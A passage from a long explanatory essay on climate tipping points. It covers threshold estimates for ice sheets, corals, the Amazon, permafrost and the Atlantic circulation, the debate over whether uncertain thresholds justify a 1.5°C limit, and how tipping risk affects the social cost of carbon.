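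Researchers call this failure to return hysteresis, and Greenland's ice sheet probably shows it. Armstrong McKay and colleagues review evidence from models and past climates suggesting that ice would cover the whole island only if global warming were below about 0.3 to 0.5°C. The existing ice sheet can persist at higher temperatures because its height keeps it cold. If it melted, cooling the planet back to 1°C of warming would not fully restore it.

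The equation also predicts a warning sign. After a small disturbance, the intact system recovers at a rate of 3x² − 1, which is 2 at r = 0, about 0.85 at r = 0.3 and zero at the fold. A system near its threshold therefore recovers more slowly, so its natural fluctuations become larger and last longer. Researchers have found such signals in western Greenland, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon. These signals suggest that a system is becoming less stable, but using them to predict when it will tip requires much stronger assumptions.

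### Abrupt, irreversible and self-amplifying

*Safe and just Earth system boundaries* warns that change in a system that can tip need not have all three properties of being abrupt, large and hard to reverse. People often assume that a tipping point brings sudden, permanent and self-driven change.

Ice-sheet collapse sustains itself and is irreversible on any timescale that matters to people, but it takes centuries or millennia. Arctic summer sea ice is disappearing quickly, and melting exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight than white ice and speeds up the loss. However, open water also loses heat fast in winter, which lets ice form again. The area of ice has shrunk in proportion to total CO2 emissions, and the loss would stop if warming stopped. Like sea-ice loss, gradual permafrost thaw has no known global threshold, but people can't put the carbon it releases back for centuries.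 The collapse of deep mixing in the Labrador Sea, between Canada and Greenland, could be self-sustaining and abrupt, taking about ten years.

An abrupt change in a climate model doesn't prove that a tipping point exists, because it can also have a simple cause, such as an abrupt change in whatever is driving the system.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues say that part of the climate system has a tipping point if change in it sustains itself beyond a warming threshold and has large effects. They include changes that take up to about 10,000 years, and even a few that people could reverse. Some other researchers require the change to be abrupt, which excludes ice sheets. So the number of climate tipping points depends partly on the definition, and a long list doesn't mean that the climate is about to change suddenly in many places.

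They also exclude systems with many small thresholds, such as frozen methane under the seabed. Each deposit may have its own tipping point, but these points are spread across a range of temperatures, so the total release rises roughly in proportion to warming.

### Where the thresholds may lie

Armstrong McKay and colleagues drew on past climates, observations and models, and used their own judgement, to give each system a central estimate, a range and a confidence level. The table shows the systems that matter most here, with temperatures given as global warming above the pre-industrial level.

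| System | Threshold (range) | Time the change takes (range) | Confidence in threshold | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs, die-off | 1.5°C (1–2) | about 10 years | high | observed bleaching, projections |
| Greenland ice sheet, collapse | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | high | ice models, past warm periods |
| West Antarctic ice sheet, collapse | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | high | observed retreat, models, past warm periods |
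| Permafrost, abrupt thaw | 1.5°C (1–2.3) | 200 years (100–300) | medium | field studies, models |
| Labrador and Irminger Seas, end of deep mixing | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years (5–50) | high | climate models |
| Amazon rainforest, dieback | 3.5°C (2–6) | 100 years (50–200) | low | models, observed loss of resilience |
| Permafrost, collapse | 4°C (3–6) | 50 years (10–300) | low | models |
| Atlantic overturning circulation, collapse | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 years (15–300) | low | past climates, models |

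Tipping counts as "possible" when warming passes the bottom of a system's threshold range and "likely" when it passes the central estimate. Human-induced warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, which makes tipping "possible" for the first five systems in the table. At 1.5°C, warming would reach the central estimates for the first four.

The four central estimates of 1.5°C are round numbers in the middle of wide ranges, which suggest that there is no cliff at 1.5°C. Greenland's threshold is rated "high confidence", but its range spans more than two degrees, so the rating can't mean that anyone knows the threshold to a tenth of a degree.

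The central estimates also do not support the claim by Schleussner and colleagues that the likelihood of tipping rises exponentially above 1.5°C. Of the 16 systems on the full list, 4 have central thresholds at or below 1.5°C, 7 at or below 2°C, 9 at or below 3°C and 14 at or below 4°C, so the number grows with warming, but not exponentially. This count is a crude measure, since it gives the winter ice of the Barents Sea the same weight as the West Antarctic ice sheet.

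Knowledge about these systems is also uneven. *Uneven attention to climate tipping points* counted 20,736 research records from 2000 to 2025 on 14 systems and found that they concentrated on Greenland and the Atlantic circulation. Abrupt permafrost thaw and mixing in the North Atlantic received much less attention, despite their low estimated thresholds. Few records dealt explicitly with abrupt transitions, hysteresis or irreversibility, so even a heavily studied system may have little research on whether it can tip.

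### Corals

Reef-building corals get most of their food from algae that live inside them. When the water stays too warm, corals expel the algae and turn white. Some recover, but long or repeated heatwaves kill them. Each reef has its own heat limit, but the limits are similar enough for bleaching to occur across a thousand kilometres at once. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore treat reefs as a single regional system.

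The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), by 160 authors, concluded that warm-water reefs "are crossing their thermal tipping point". It put the threshold at 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* (2025) reported the conclusion about reefs as the planet having "officially passed its first climate tipping point".

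The coral specialists behind the finding were more careful on a question-and-answer page in Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, where they wrote, "We’re not saying everything is now lost." To them, passing the threshold means that the decline of reefs accelerates until few can still feed people, shelter fish and protect coasts. They expect reefs to respond at different speeds, and they want more money for conservation, which would make little sense if all reefs were doomed.

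The specialists had already used 1.2°C in the 2023 edition, and warming had passed it by then. They gave two main reasons for waiting until 2025 to make the claim. They had become much more certain that warming would exceed 1.5°C, the top of their range, and the bleaching event of 2023 to 2025 had been the most severe on record. Such severe bleaching is strong evidence of stress, although bleaching doesn't always kill a reef.

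The report also calls it virtually certain, with a probability above 99 per cent, that reefs will tip even if warming settles at 1.5°C, because it treats 1.5°C as the top of the range. The 2022 range has 1.5°C as its central estimate and ends at 2°C, which would make the outcome much less certain. Both assessments project very heavy losses, and the UN Environment Programme's September 2026 report is similarly pessimistic. The disagreement is mostly about how many surviving reefs would count as having avoided the tipping point.

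Corals also show that temperature isn't the only influence on a threshold. Overfishing, sewage and fertiliser weaken reefs, so reducing these pressures can help some reefs survive heat that would otherwise kill them.

### Greenland and West Antarctica

Three ice-sheet models put Greenland's threshold at 1.6°C (with a range of 0.8 to 3.2°C), 1.5°C and 2.7°C. In a fourth, which also simulates how the atmosphere responds to the shrinking ice, there is no single temperature at which the ice sheet collapses. The IPCC therefore concluded in 2021 that there was limited evidence for irreversible loss below 3°C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues, however, saw a sign of self-sustaining melt in the fourth model, because some of the loss became irreversible once the ice sheet had shed enough water to raise the sea by 3.5 metres, which corresponds to about 2 to 2.5°C of warming.

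Evidence from past climates supports a low threshold for losing Greenland's ice sheet. The ice probably collapsed during a long warm period about 400,000 years ago, when the planet was roughly 1.1 to 2.1°C warmer than in pre-industrial times and the sea was 6 to 13 metres higher. But that warmth lasted for thousands of years, so it shows how the ice sheet responds to sustained warming at that level, not to a single warm century.

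The West Antarctic ice sheet tips in a different way. Much of its ice rests on rock below sea level, and in many places the rock slopes downwards towards the interior. Warm seawater melts the ice at the grounding line, where the ice leaves the rock and starts to float. As this line retreats down the slope, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster, so the line retreats further. At Thwaites Glacier, the grounding line was about 30 kilometres from a ridge under the ice and retreating towards it by about a kilometre a year. Some models suggest that irreversible retreat is already under way, and that losing Thwaites could destabilise much of the ice sheet.

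The estimate of 1 to 3°C for West Antarctica's threshold is much lower than the 3.5 to 5.5°C given in Lenton and colleagues' 2008 paper. Alex Robinson, an ice-sheet researcher who was not involved in the 2022 reassessment, said in Carbon Brief's *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger ‘multiple’ tipping points* that he thought the world was getting "very close" to the tipping points for both ice sheets. According to the 2025 report, parts of the polar ice sheets may already have passed their tipping points, which would eventually raise sea level by several metres.

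If the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets have passed their tipping points, nobody will notice a sudden change. Greenland would take at least 1,000 years to melt and West Antarctica at least 500, and both would melt faster the further the temperature rose above the threshold. By limiting warming, people can therefore still influence whether coastal cities get centuries or millennia to adapt, even if an ice sheet is certain to collapse.

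### The Amazon and permafrost

The Amazon forest makes part of its own rain. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and it falls as rain further west. This recycling supplies about a third of the basin's rainfall, and up to 70 per cent in some parts. If enough trees die, rainfall decreases, which kills more trees and lets fires spread more easily. About 40 per cent of the forest may already be in places where the climate could support either rainforest or a degraded, savanna-like landscape.

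The evidence that warming alone would cause forest dieback is weak. In one older generation of climate models, two show it, at 2.5°C and 6.2°C of warming. Most newer models don't, but models of this kind have underestimated how many trees are dying and probably exaggerated how much extra CO2 helps trees grow. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated the threshold at 3.5°C of warming, with low confidence.

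The 2025 report gives 1.5 to 2°C. Much of the apparent drop is because this figure covers the combined effect of warming and deforestation, while the 2022 figure leaves out deforestation. Earlier research suggested that clearing 40 per cent of the forest could cause dieback without any warming, and that clearing 20 to 25 per cent might be enough when combined with warming. About 17 per cent had been cleared by the time of the 2022 paper. Brazil and its neighbours therefore have some control over the warming threshold, because protecting any part of the forest helps the rest withstand warming.

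Partial dieback would release about 30 billion tonnes of carbon, or 110 billion tonnes of CO2. That is nearly as much as the carbon budget for 1.5°C as of June 2026, though the release would take about a century.

Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, holds about 1,035 billion tonnes of carbon. Most of the expected thaw is gradual and follows the temperature. But in some places the ground slumps or new lakes form, which exposes deeper soil and speeds up the thaw. This local thawing could add about 50 per cent to the emissions from gradual thaw. A faster collapse might occur at around 4°C of global warming, if carbon-rich soil dried out or warmed so quickly that heat from its own decay kept it thawing. That collapse could release 125 to 250 billion tonnes of carbon and add 0.2 to 0.4°C of warming.

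Permafrost therefore looks more like a growing surcharge on warming than a bomb with a timer, at least below about 3°C.

### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt makes the water heavy enough to sink. If the flow weakens, it brings less salt north, so less water sinks and the flow weakens further. Global warming hinders the sinking by warming the surface water and adding fresh water from rain and Greenland's melting ice.

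Records of past climates show that the Atlantic overturning circulation has switched abruptly between strong and weak states many times. If it collapsed, parts of the North Atlantic region could cool by 4 to 10°C, and monsoon rains in Africa and Asia would weaken. Most researchers accept that a collapse is physically possible but disagree on how close it is.

In 2019 the IPCC called a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely, but physically plausible". In 2021 it changed "very unlikely" to "unlikely", with only medium confidence. Standard climate models mostly showed a gradual decline, but the IPCC judged that these models tended to make the circulation too stable, and the models left out meltwater from rapid loss of Greenland's ice. The low end of Armstrong McKay and colleagues' range for the warming threshold, 1.4°C, comes from a single model in which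 the circulation collapsed in three runs, at 1.4 to 1.9°C.

In July 2023, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, by the physicist Peter Ditlevsen and the statistician Susanne Ditlevsen, gave 2057 as its central estimate for the collapse, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095. Continuous direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a substitute. They found that fluctuations in these temperatures had become larger and longer-lasting, as the fold equation predicts for a system near its threshold. They then assumed that the circulation was moving towards a fold at a steady rate, and calculated when its stable state would disappear. The *Guardian*'s headline used the earliest year in the range, as the "12 years" headlines had done in 2018.

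This calculation depends on three assumptions. The surface temperatures have to reflect the circulation rather than winds, clouds or pollution. The changes in the fluctuations have to be real and not a product of better measurement, since ships in 1870 took far fewer readings than satellites do now. And the circulation has to be approaching a fold at a steady rate, which short records can hardly test. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues varied the data and assumptions in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), and the same method gave tipping dates from 2050 to 8065. The fluctuations may still be a sign that the circulation is losing stability, but they can't be used to predict when it will tip.

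In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (2024), René van Westen and colleagues added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a complex climate model. They increased the flow very slowly over about 2,000 simulated years, until the circulation tipped and then collapsed within about a century. This showed that the tipping seen in simple equations also occurs in a much more detailed model. Before the collapse, the amount of salt and fresh water that the circulation carried across the Atlantic's southern edge changed in a distinctive way. Observations suggest that the real ocean is moving in the same direction.

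Van Westen and colleagues didn't give a date for the collapse, and their experiment doesn't imply one. The collapse in their model required many times more fresh water than Greenland now loses each year. They attributed this partly to model errors that make the circulation too stable. That is plausible, but such errors also make it hard to estimate how much fresh water the real Atlantic circulation could take before collapsing.

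*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (2025), by Jonathan Baker and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence against a complete collapse. They examined 34 climate models under extreme conditions, such as a sudden quadrupling of CO2 or a huge flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic. The circulation weakened in every model but didn't stop completely in any. Winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface, so an equal amount of water had to sink somewhere. In most models the Pacific began to take over some of the sinking, but not enough to replace the Atlantic.

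This is a good physical reason to doubt that the flow would stop completely. However, the models may be too stable, a bias the IPCC warned about, and a circulation that has lost most of its strength could still badly disrupt Europe's climate and the monsoons.

Later in 2025, *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, by Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues, examined model runs that continue past 2100, when most runs end. The northern circulation shut down in 70 per cent of these longer runs with high emissions, 37 per cent with intermediate emissions and 25 per cent with low emissions. The shutdown typically came several decades after deep winter mixing stopped. These percentages describe a small set of runs and are not probabilities for the real ocean.

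The 2025 report Global Tipping Points used similar evidence. It describes many models in which deep mixing collapses before 2050 and the circulation then declines to a weak state. The report puts the circulation at risk of collapse below 2°C and cannot rule out that it has already passed its tipping point. This is compatible with the 2022 estimate of 4°C, because that estimate's range began at 1.4°C.

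The disagreement is narrower than headlines suggest. The circulation could weaken this century, lose its deep northern branch next century and still keep some flow because of southern winds. That outcome would be consistent with the IPCC, Drijfhout and Baker. The circulation might also pass the point at which a later shutdown becomes unavoidable decades before anyone could confirm it. The main open questions are how much it would weaken at a given level of warming and whether it would recover if temperatures fell. The estimated range for the threshold more than tripled in width between 2008 and 2022, from 3.5–5.5°C to 1.4–8°C.

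### Why a brief exceedance may not tip a slow system

Passing a threshold for a short time doesn't necessarily tip a system. In the fold equation, when r is only slightly above 0.385, the feedback and the brake still almost cancel out near where the intact state was, so the system moves away very slowly at first. If r falls back below the threshold soon enough, the intact state reappears while the system is still close by, and the system returns to it.

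Paul Ritchie and colleagues applied this to the climate in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (2021). For a small exceedance, the safe limit has the form

h × t² < C

where h is how far the push rises above the threshold at its peak, t is how long it stays above it and C depends on the system. For a push that rises and falls along a parabola, the fold equation gives C ≈ 2.3 in its own units. Slow systems have a much larger C than fast ones.

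Time matters more than height in this formula because t is squared. If an ice sheet can just withstand 100 years above its threshold with a peak of 0.1°C above it, it could also withstand 50 years with a peak of 0.4°C, but 200 years only if the peak were no higher than 0.025°C.

The times in the table above indicate which systems could benefit if warming returned below 1.5°C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues think the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might avoid collapse if this happened within an uncertain period, probably decades. The Atlantic circulation could collapse in about 50 years, so it probably allows less time. Corals allow almost none, because a single hot season can kill them.

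Researchers have since tested longer and more realistic overshoots. In *Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades in a network model* (2023), Nico Wunderling and colleagues simulated the two ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon, and their effects on one another. For example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the circulation, and a collapsed circulation would cool Greenland. Overshoots increased the risk of tipping by up to 72 per cent compared with reaching the same final temperature without an overshoot.

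*Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* models the same four systems. It estimates a 45 per cent risk (range 23 to 71 per cent) that at least one would tip by 2300 if the world followed current policies until 2100 and later brought warming back below 1.5°C. In the models, the risk rose with every extra tenth of a degree of overshoot, and much faster once peak warming exceeded 2°C. The models are simple and take their thresholds from assessments such as that of Armstrong McKay and colleagues, so they are better for comparing overshoots than for predicting what will happen.

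Warming keeps using up this limited tolerance until it falls below the system's own threshold, which may be lower than 1.5°C. If Greenland's threshold is 1.2°C, a world that peaks at 1.8°C and then settles at 1.5°C never drops back below it. The coral specialists want warming to return below 1.2°C and eventually to 1°C. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, going from 1.5 to 1.2°C through CO2 removal alone would require removing about 670 billion tonnes more than people emit, the equivalent of 16 years of current emissions.

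## Whether uncertain tipping points can justify a fixed limit

If governments knew exactly where a tipping point was, they could set a temperature limit just below it. For most climate systems they have only a range, often more than a degree wide. In a December 2024 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and nine co-authors argue that the term "tipping point" covers too many unlike things, that the urgency it conveys doesn't produce action by itself, and that the thresholds are too uncertain for setting targets.

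### One term for many things

Researchers now write about tipping points in ocean currents, migration, insurance markets, electric cars and food waste. Kopp and colleagues doubt that anybody can learn much about all of these from one framework. People also disagree about which social tipping points are good. In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might reach "a tipping point with irreversible consequences", an outcome that campaigners for a phase-out would have welcomed.

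Kopp and three other researchers had made a narrower version of this complaint in *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016). They objected to economists treating slow changes such as ice-sheet collapse as sudden economic catastrophes, and called the link between tipping points and economic losses "tenuous".

Some researchers who study tipping accept much of the criticism. In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) compare their field to catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that became fashionable in the 1970s. People applied it to fields from biology to linguistics, often loosely and without a way to test it, and it fell out of favour. To avoid the same fate, Börner and Dijkstra define a tipping event as a lasting change that is driven by self-amplifying feedback and is out of proportion to its trigger. The change may be slow, and it may be reversible.

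Their test starts by assuming that a system responded in proportion to what was driving it. If that assumption can't explain the record, the change lasts, and a plausible feedback accounts for it, the system counts as having tipped. This makes the concept more precise, but the test needs a record of the change, so a government can't use it to learn in advance which temperature to avoid.

### Whether urgency leads to action

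Kopp and colleagues think people act on threats that seem fairly certain and near in both place and time, whereas most tipping points seem remote and abstract. They also point out that democracies tend to change policy after a visible disaster. New York City, for example, spent heavily on adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce, "Today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing."

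This is the least certain part of their case. They acknowledge that few studies have tested how people respond to tipping points in particular, and they present several of their claims as hypotheses, including that talk of tipping points encourages doomism. Tim Lenton, who led the 2008 paper that defined climate tipping points, told Grist that in his experience the idea helps people understand the risks. Neither his experience nor general theories about how people respond to threats can settle how people respond to talk of tipping points.

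### What a limit of 1.49°C would need

The argument about targets is stronger. Kopp and colleagues imagine that scientists knew that sustained warming above exactly 1.50°C would doom the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets and the world's coral reefs. It might then make sense to make a great effort, perhaps even using solar geoengineering, to hold warming to 1.49°C. But if the threshold could be anywhere within a range of two degrees, stopping at 1.49°C instead of 1.51°C removes only a small part of the risk, so special effort at that point isn't worthwhile.

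The same reasoning applies to James Hansen's claim to a state utilities regulator that "even the emissions from one Iowa coal plant" could push ice sheets past a tipping point. This is possible but extremely unlikely, and equally so for every other coal plant of the same size, which is a reason to charge all of them for the risk.

Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that even many participants in the climate negotiations confused the agreed temperature limits with tipping points. Kopp worries that if people think scientists called 1.5°C a tipping point, and then notice nothing when warming passes it, they will trust scientists less. His co-author Elisabeth Gilmore gave their alternative in a Rutgers University press release: "1.45°C is bad, and 1.55°C is worse".

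### When there may be no threshold temperature

If a threshold temperature exists, scientists could in principle find it, however wide today's range is, but the Atlantic overturning circulation may not have one. In some models, identical emissions sometimes stop the circulation and sometimes don't, because of chance variations in the weather and ocean. If the real circulation behaves this way, more research might give a better estimate of the probability of collapse at each temperature, but it would never find a single temperature at which collapse begins.

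The fold equation, dx/dt = r + x − x³, where r is the push from warming, shows how this can happen. A knock tips the intact system if it moves x past the unstable stretch. The knock must move x by 1 at r = 0, but by only 0.45 at r = 0.3, and the required knock falls to zero at the fold, where r is 0.385. Warming therefore makes it steadily easier for an unlucky series of winters to tip the system.

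Researchers call this noise-induced tipping. Börner and Dijkstra say the real boundary lies between states of the system and depends on much more than temperature. They add that a system can tip long after it crosses a threshold in the forcing, or without ever crossing one. The Atlantic example therefore shows that even perfect knowledge of the physics might leave governments with a risk that rises with warming and no obvious place to draw a line. It doesn't show that tipping is unreal, and Kopp and colleagues don't claim that it does.

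### The case for caution

Lenton complained to Grist that Kopp's paper misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify their terms and might leave readers thinking tipping points don't exist. That seems a little unfair, because Kopp and colleagues call many of these phenomena important and well worth studying. They want planners to prepare for them under another name, such as "potential surprises".

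Not knowing where a threshold lies is a reason to be careful. The University of Exeter's 2025 report on tipping points, led by Lenton, says that by the time anyone is certain a system has tipped, it will be too late to prevent it, and concludes that acting in advance is the only credible way to manage the risk.

This argument still holds despite the criticism. The central estimate of the warming that would trigger a collapse of the Atlantic circulation is 4°C, but the range starts at 1.4°C. A government that took the range seriously would see some danger at 2°C and cut emissions faster than one that relied on the central estimate and saw none. The argument is even stronger for ice sheets, which could be committed to collapse for decades before anyone could confirm it. *Uneven attention to climate tipping points*, which Lenton co-wrote, found that only 8.1 per cent of the publications it examined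 dealt directly with tipping behaviour, so the ranges may not narrow soon.

But caution doesn't justify 1.5°C in particular. If a system's threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 3°C, then 1.4°C may already be too much and 2°C may be fine. The Exeter report says that every fraction of a degree matters, which follows from the evidence. It also says that exceeding 1.5°C puts the world in a "danger zone", which suggests a boundary there, although it puts the threshold for coral reefs at 1.2°C.

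Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Climate tipping points* that economic models treating tipping as very improbable have suggested 3°C of warming as the best compromise between costs and benefits. If tipping is more likely than that, they argued, the best compromise is a lower temperature, consistent with a 1.5°C limit, and requires an emergency response. They are right that it would be lower, but how much lower has to be calculated from how likely tipping is and how much harm it does.

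The two camps would give governments much the same advice about emissions. Kopp and colleagues ask what people would do only if they knew that a tipping point was close. Coastal planners in some places already allow for the rapid collapse of an ice sheet. For most other systems, the only options beyond faster emissions cuts are emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight or engineering the ice. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on early warnings of tipping, likewise finds that a warning's usefulness depends on what decisions its recipient can make. It also cites an argument that publicly relying on the precautionary principle can damage scientists' credibility.

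### What an unknown threshold does to the price of a tonne

Suppose that crossing a temperature threshold would cause $20 trillion of damage, and ignore all other harm from warming. The table compares the value of avoiding a tonne of CO2 when everyone knows the threshold is at 2°C with the value when the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3°C.

| Where warming would otherwise peak | Threshold known to be 2°C | Threshold anywhere from 1 to 3°C |
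|---|---|---|
| 1.8°C | $0 | $4.50 |
| 2.01°C | about $450 | $4.50 |
| 2.5°C | $0 | $4.50 |

The $450 per tonne comes from holding warming to 1.99°C instead of 2.01°C. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that means avoiding 44 billion tonnes, about a year of emissions. Dividing $20 trillion by 44 billion tonnes gives roughly $450 per tonne. In the other two rows, a year's emissions do not change whether warming crosses 2°C.

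When nobody knows where the threshold is, each tenth of a degree adds 5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it, or $1 trillion of expected damage. It takes about 220 billion tonnes of CO2 to warm the world by a tenth of a degree, so the expected damage is $4.50 per tonne. The total danger is the same in both columns, but uncertainty spreads it over the 4,400 billion tonnes that would warm the world from 1 to 3°C, instead of concentrating it on one year's emissions.

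A more realistic range would make some temperatures more likely than others to be the threshold, so the expected harm from each increment of warming would rise and fall gently across the range. Adding more systems with different ranges would smooth it further. It would peak sharply only if several thresholds were both well known and close together.

The price also changes as people learn. If warming reaches 2°C and the system is known not to have tipped, the threshold must lie between 2 and 3°C, and the value of avoiding a tonne doubles to $9. If the system has tipped, avoiding a tonne no longer helps to prevent that loss. *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* (2019) finds this pattern in a full economic model. The best carbon tax is high before tipping, to prevent or delay it, and falls as soon as tipping happens, even though the damage then takes 50 years to unfold. In the real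 world, many other thresholds would remain, and with a slow ice sheet nobody would know whether it had tipped.

### How economists put a number on it

Economists call the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide the social cost of carbon. Their models add up all the future harm, giving less weight to later harm. *Watch your step* (2014), by Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, adds an unknown threshold to such a model. The policymaker in the model learns as in the example above, because each new temperature reached without tipping rules out some possible thresholds.

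*The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) models tipping as a change that either raises the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C, or weakens the natural absorption of CO2 by 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Tipping therefore makes every later tonne of CO2 more harmful, rather than destroying a fixed amount of wealth. A tonne emitted before tipping causes its ordinary damage and also slightly raises the chance of tipping.

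Lemoine and Traeger found that the possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax and lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. In a 2016 paper with three tipping points that could trigger one another, the best tax nearly doubled and the best peak fell by about 1°C. Subtracting these reductions from the 3°C that Lenton and colleagues criticised would leave 2 to 2.5°C. The comparison is rough because the models start from different assumptions, but it suggests that a limit of 1.5°C needs other arguments as well.

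*Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes* models tipping differently, as a blow to the economy's productivity whose timing, size and type are unknown. In this model, the best response is to adjust how much capital the economy builds up as well as to price carbon.

In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), Dietz, Rising and colleagues aimed for more realistic physics. They found 52 papers on the economics of tipping points and judged that only 21 had a proper geophysical basis. They considered approaches such as the sudden jump in climate sensitivity in Lemoine and Traeger's model useful for general insights, but unrealistic and hard to calibrate. They then combined existing models of eight tipping points into one and ran it 10,000 times with different assumptions. Some of these tipping points, such as thawing permafrost, unfold gradually,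 while others start at random, with a probability that rises with temperature.

Without tipping points, a tonne of CO2 caused $52.03 of expected damage. With all eight it caused $64.80, an increase of 24.5 per cent.

| Tipping point | Change in the cost of a tonne |
|---|---|
| Frozen methane under the seabed | +13.1% |
| Permafrost thaw | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
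| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon dieback | +0.1% |
| Slower Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Loss of reflective ice and snow | −1.7% |

More than half of the increase comes from seabed methane, which isn't on Armstrong McKay and colleagues' list of tipping points. It is also the most uncertain item, with a contribution that ranges from 4.1 to 49.2 per cent depending on how much methane escapes. The other seven together raise the cost by about 11 per cent, to roughly $58.

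Some possible outcomes are also much worse than the average. When Dietz and colleagues varied all their main assumptions together, tipping points raised the cost of a tonne by an expected 42.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from −0.3 to +186 per cent. In about a tenth of the runs, they at least doubled it. A society that strongly dislikes risk should pay more than the average to avoid such outcomes, and in a version of the model with high risk aversion the increase rose to 58.2 per cent.

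### What the models leave out

The two negative numbers in the table have different causes. The number for reflective ice and snow is negative because standard estimates of warming already assume a constant effect from melting, and in reality this effect weakens as the ice runs out. The number for the Atlantic circulation is negative mostly because the model counts the cooling that a slower circulation would bring to Europe, which offsets some warming there, but leaves out changes in rain, wind and ocean life. According to the Exeter report, a full collapse of the circulation would threaten food and water supplies around the world. Similarly, the model treats the loss of the Amazon forest purely as a release of carbon.

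Ice sheets contribute little partly because their damage comes late. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, $1,000 of damage in 200 years counts as less than $3 today. Someone who thinks the people alive then matter as much as people now will put a much higher value on that damage. Dietz and colleagues add that their ice-sheet models predict less melting than those the IPCC used.

In *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2022) particularly criticised Dietz and colleagues' estimate that tipping points would reduce consumption per person by about 1.4 per cent at 6°C of warming. The planet was last that warm some 40 million years ago, and Keen and colleagues thought the estimate failed a basic "smell test".

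In *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), Dietz and his co-authors pointed out that 1.4 per cent is only the damage that tipping adds to the much larger damage from warming itself. They also agreed that their numbers were probably too low, as they had said in the original paper. In an extreme case that they consider unlikely, warming reduces economic growth and not just the size of the economy in a given year, and tipping points then add 87 per cent to a cost that is already thousands of dollars per tonne.

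The reply clears up the misunderstanding, but the estimate still looks too low. It rises from about 1 per cent at 3°C of warming to only about 1.4 per cent at 6°C. Such a small increase is hard to believe when a world 6°C warmer would have so little in common with today's, and it probably has more to do with the harms the study leaves out than with the climate. The study is better evidence that tipping points raise the price of a tonne than of how much they raise it.

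Every such model also needs a probability for each outcome, and nobody has a good estimate for many tipping points. Kopp and colleagues want scientists to distinguish outcomes that are known to be unlikely from those whose likelihood is unknown. When the likelihood is unknown, they recommend describing a plausible bad case and checking whether a plan could cope with it. For example, an engineer who doesn't know the odds that the West Antarctic ice sheet will collapse can still design a sea wall that people can raise later.

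### Choosing a limit anyway

A government can still derive a temperature limit from an uncertain threshold if it first decides how much risk to accept. Suppose scientists judge that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3°C. A government that accepts a 10 per cent chance of crossing it should set the limit at 1.2°C, one that accepts 25 per cent at 1.5°C, and one that accepts 50 per cent at 2°C.

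A fixed temperature limit can raise the price of carbon in economic models. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* reports results from the 2023 version of DICE, the climate-economy model that Nordhaus developed. The cost of a tonne of emissions is $50 if the world follows the policy that best balances costs and benefits, and $76 if it has to stay below 2°C. The paper explains that a strict limit has the same effect as a damage curve with a sharp kink at that temperature, so the model acts as if damage increased abruptly at 2°C, whether or not it does in nature.

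A government might reasonably want the higher price as insurance against harms that the models omit. It could also get that insurance by charging more for every tonne, without setting a temperature limit. Either way, the year in which warming passes the limit is not special in the calculation of tipping risk. In the example with the unknown threshold, a tonne adds $4.50 of expected damage whether it is emitted the year before warming reaches 1.5°C or the year after.

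## What deadlines do to cooperation, motivation and policy

A climate deadline could be useful even if nothing in nature changes on the date, as long as it gets people to cut emissions sooner. Researchers have tested thresholds in laboratory games played for real money, and deadlines and warnings by giving people different messages to read. The games produce much bigger effects than the messages but are further from real climate policy.

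### Games in which everyone can lose

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, the players risked losing all of it, with a probability they knew from the start. Players could see each other's payments but not discuss them.

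When the risk of losing everything was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target and the other five only just missed it. At 50 per cent one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 per cent none did.

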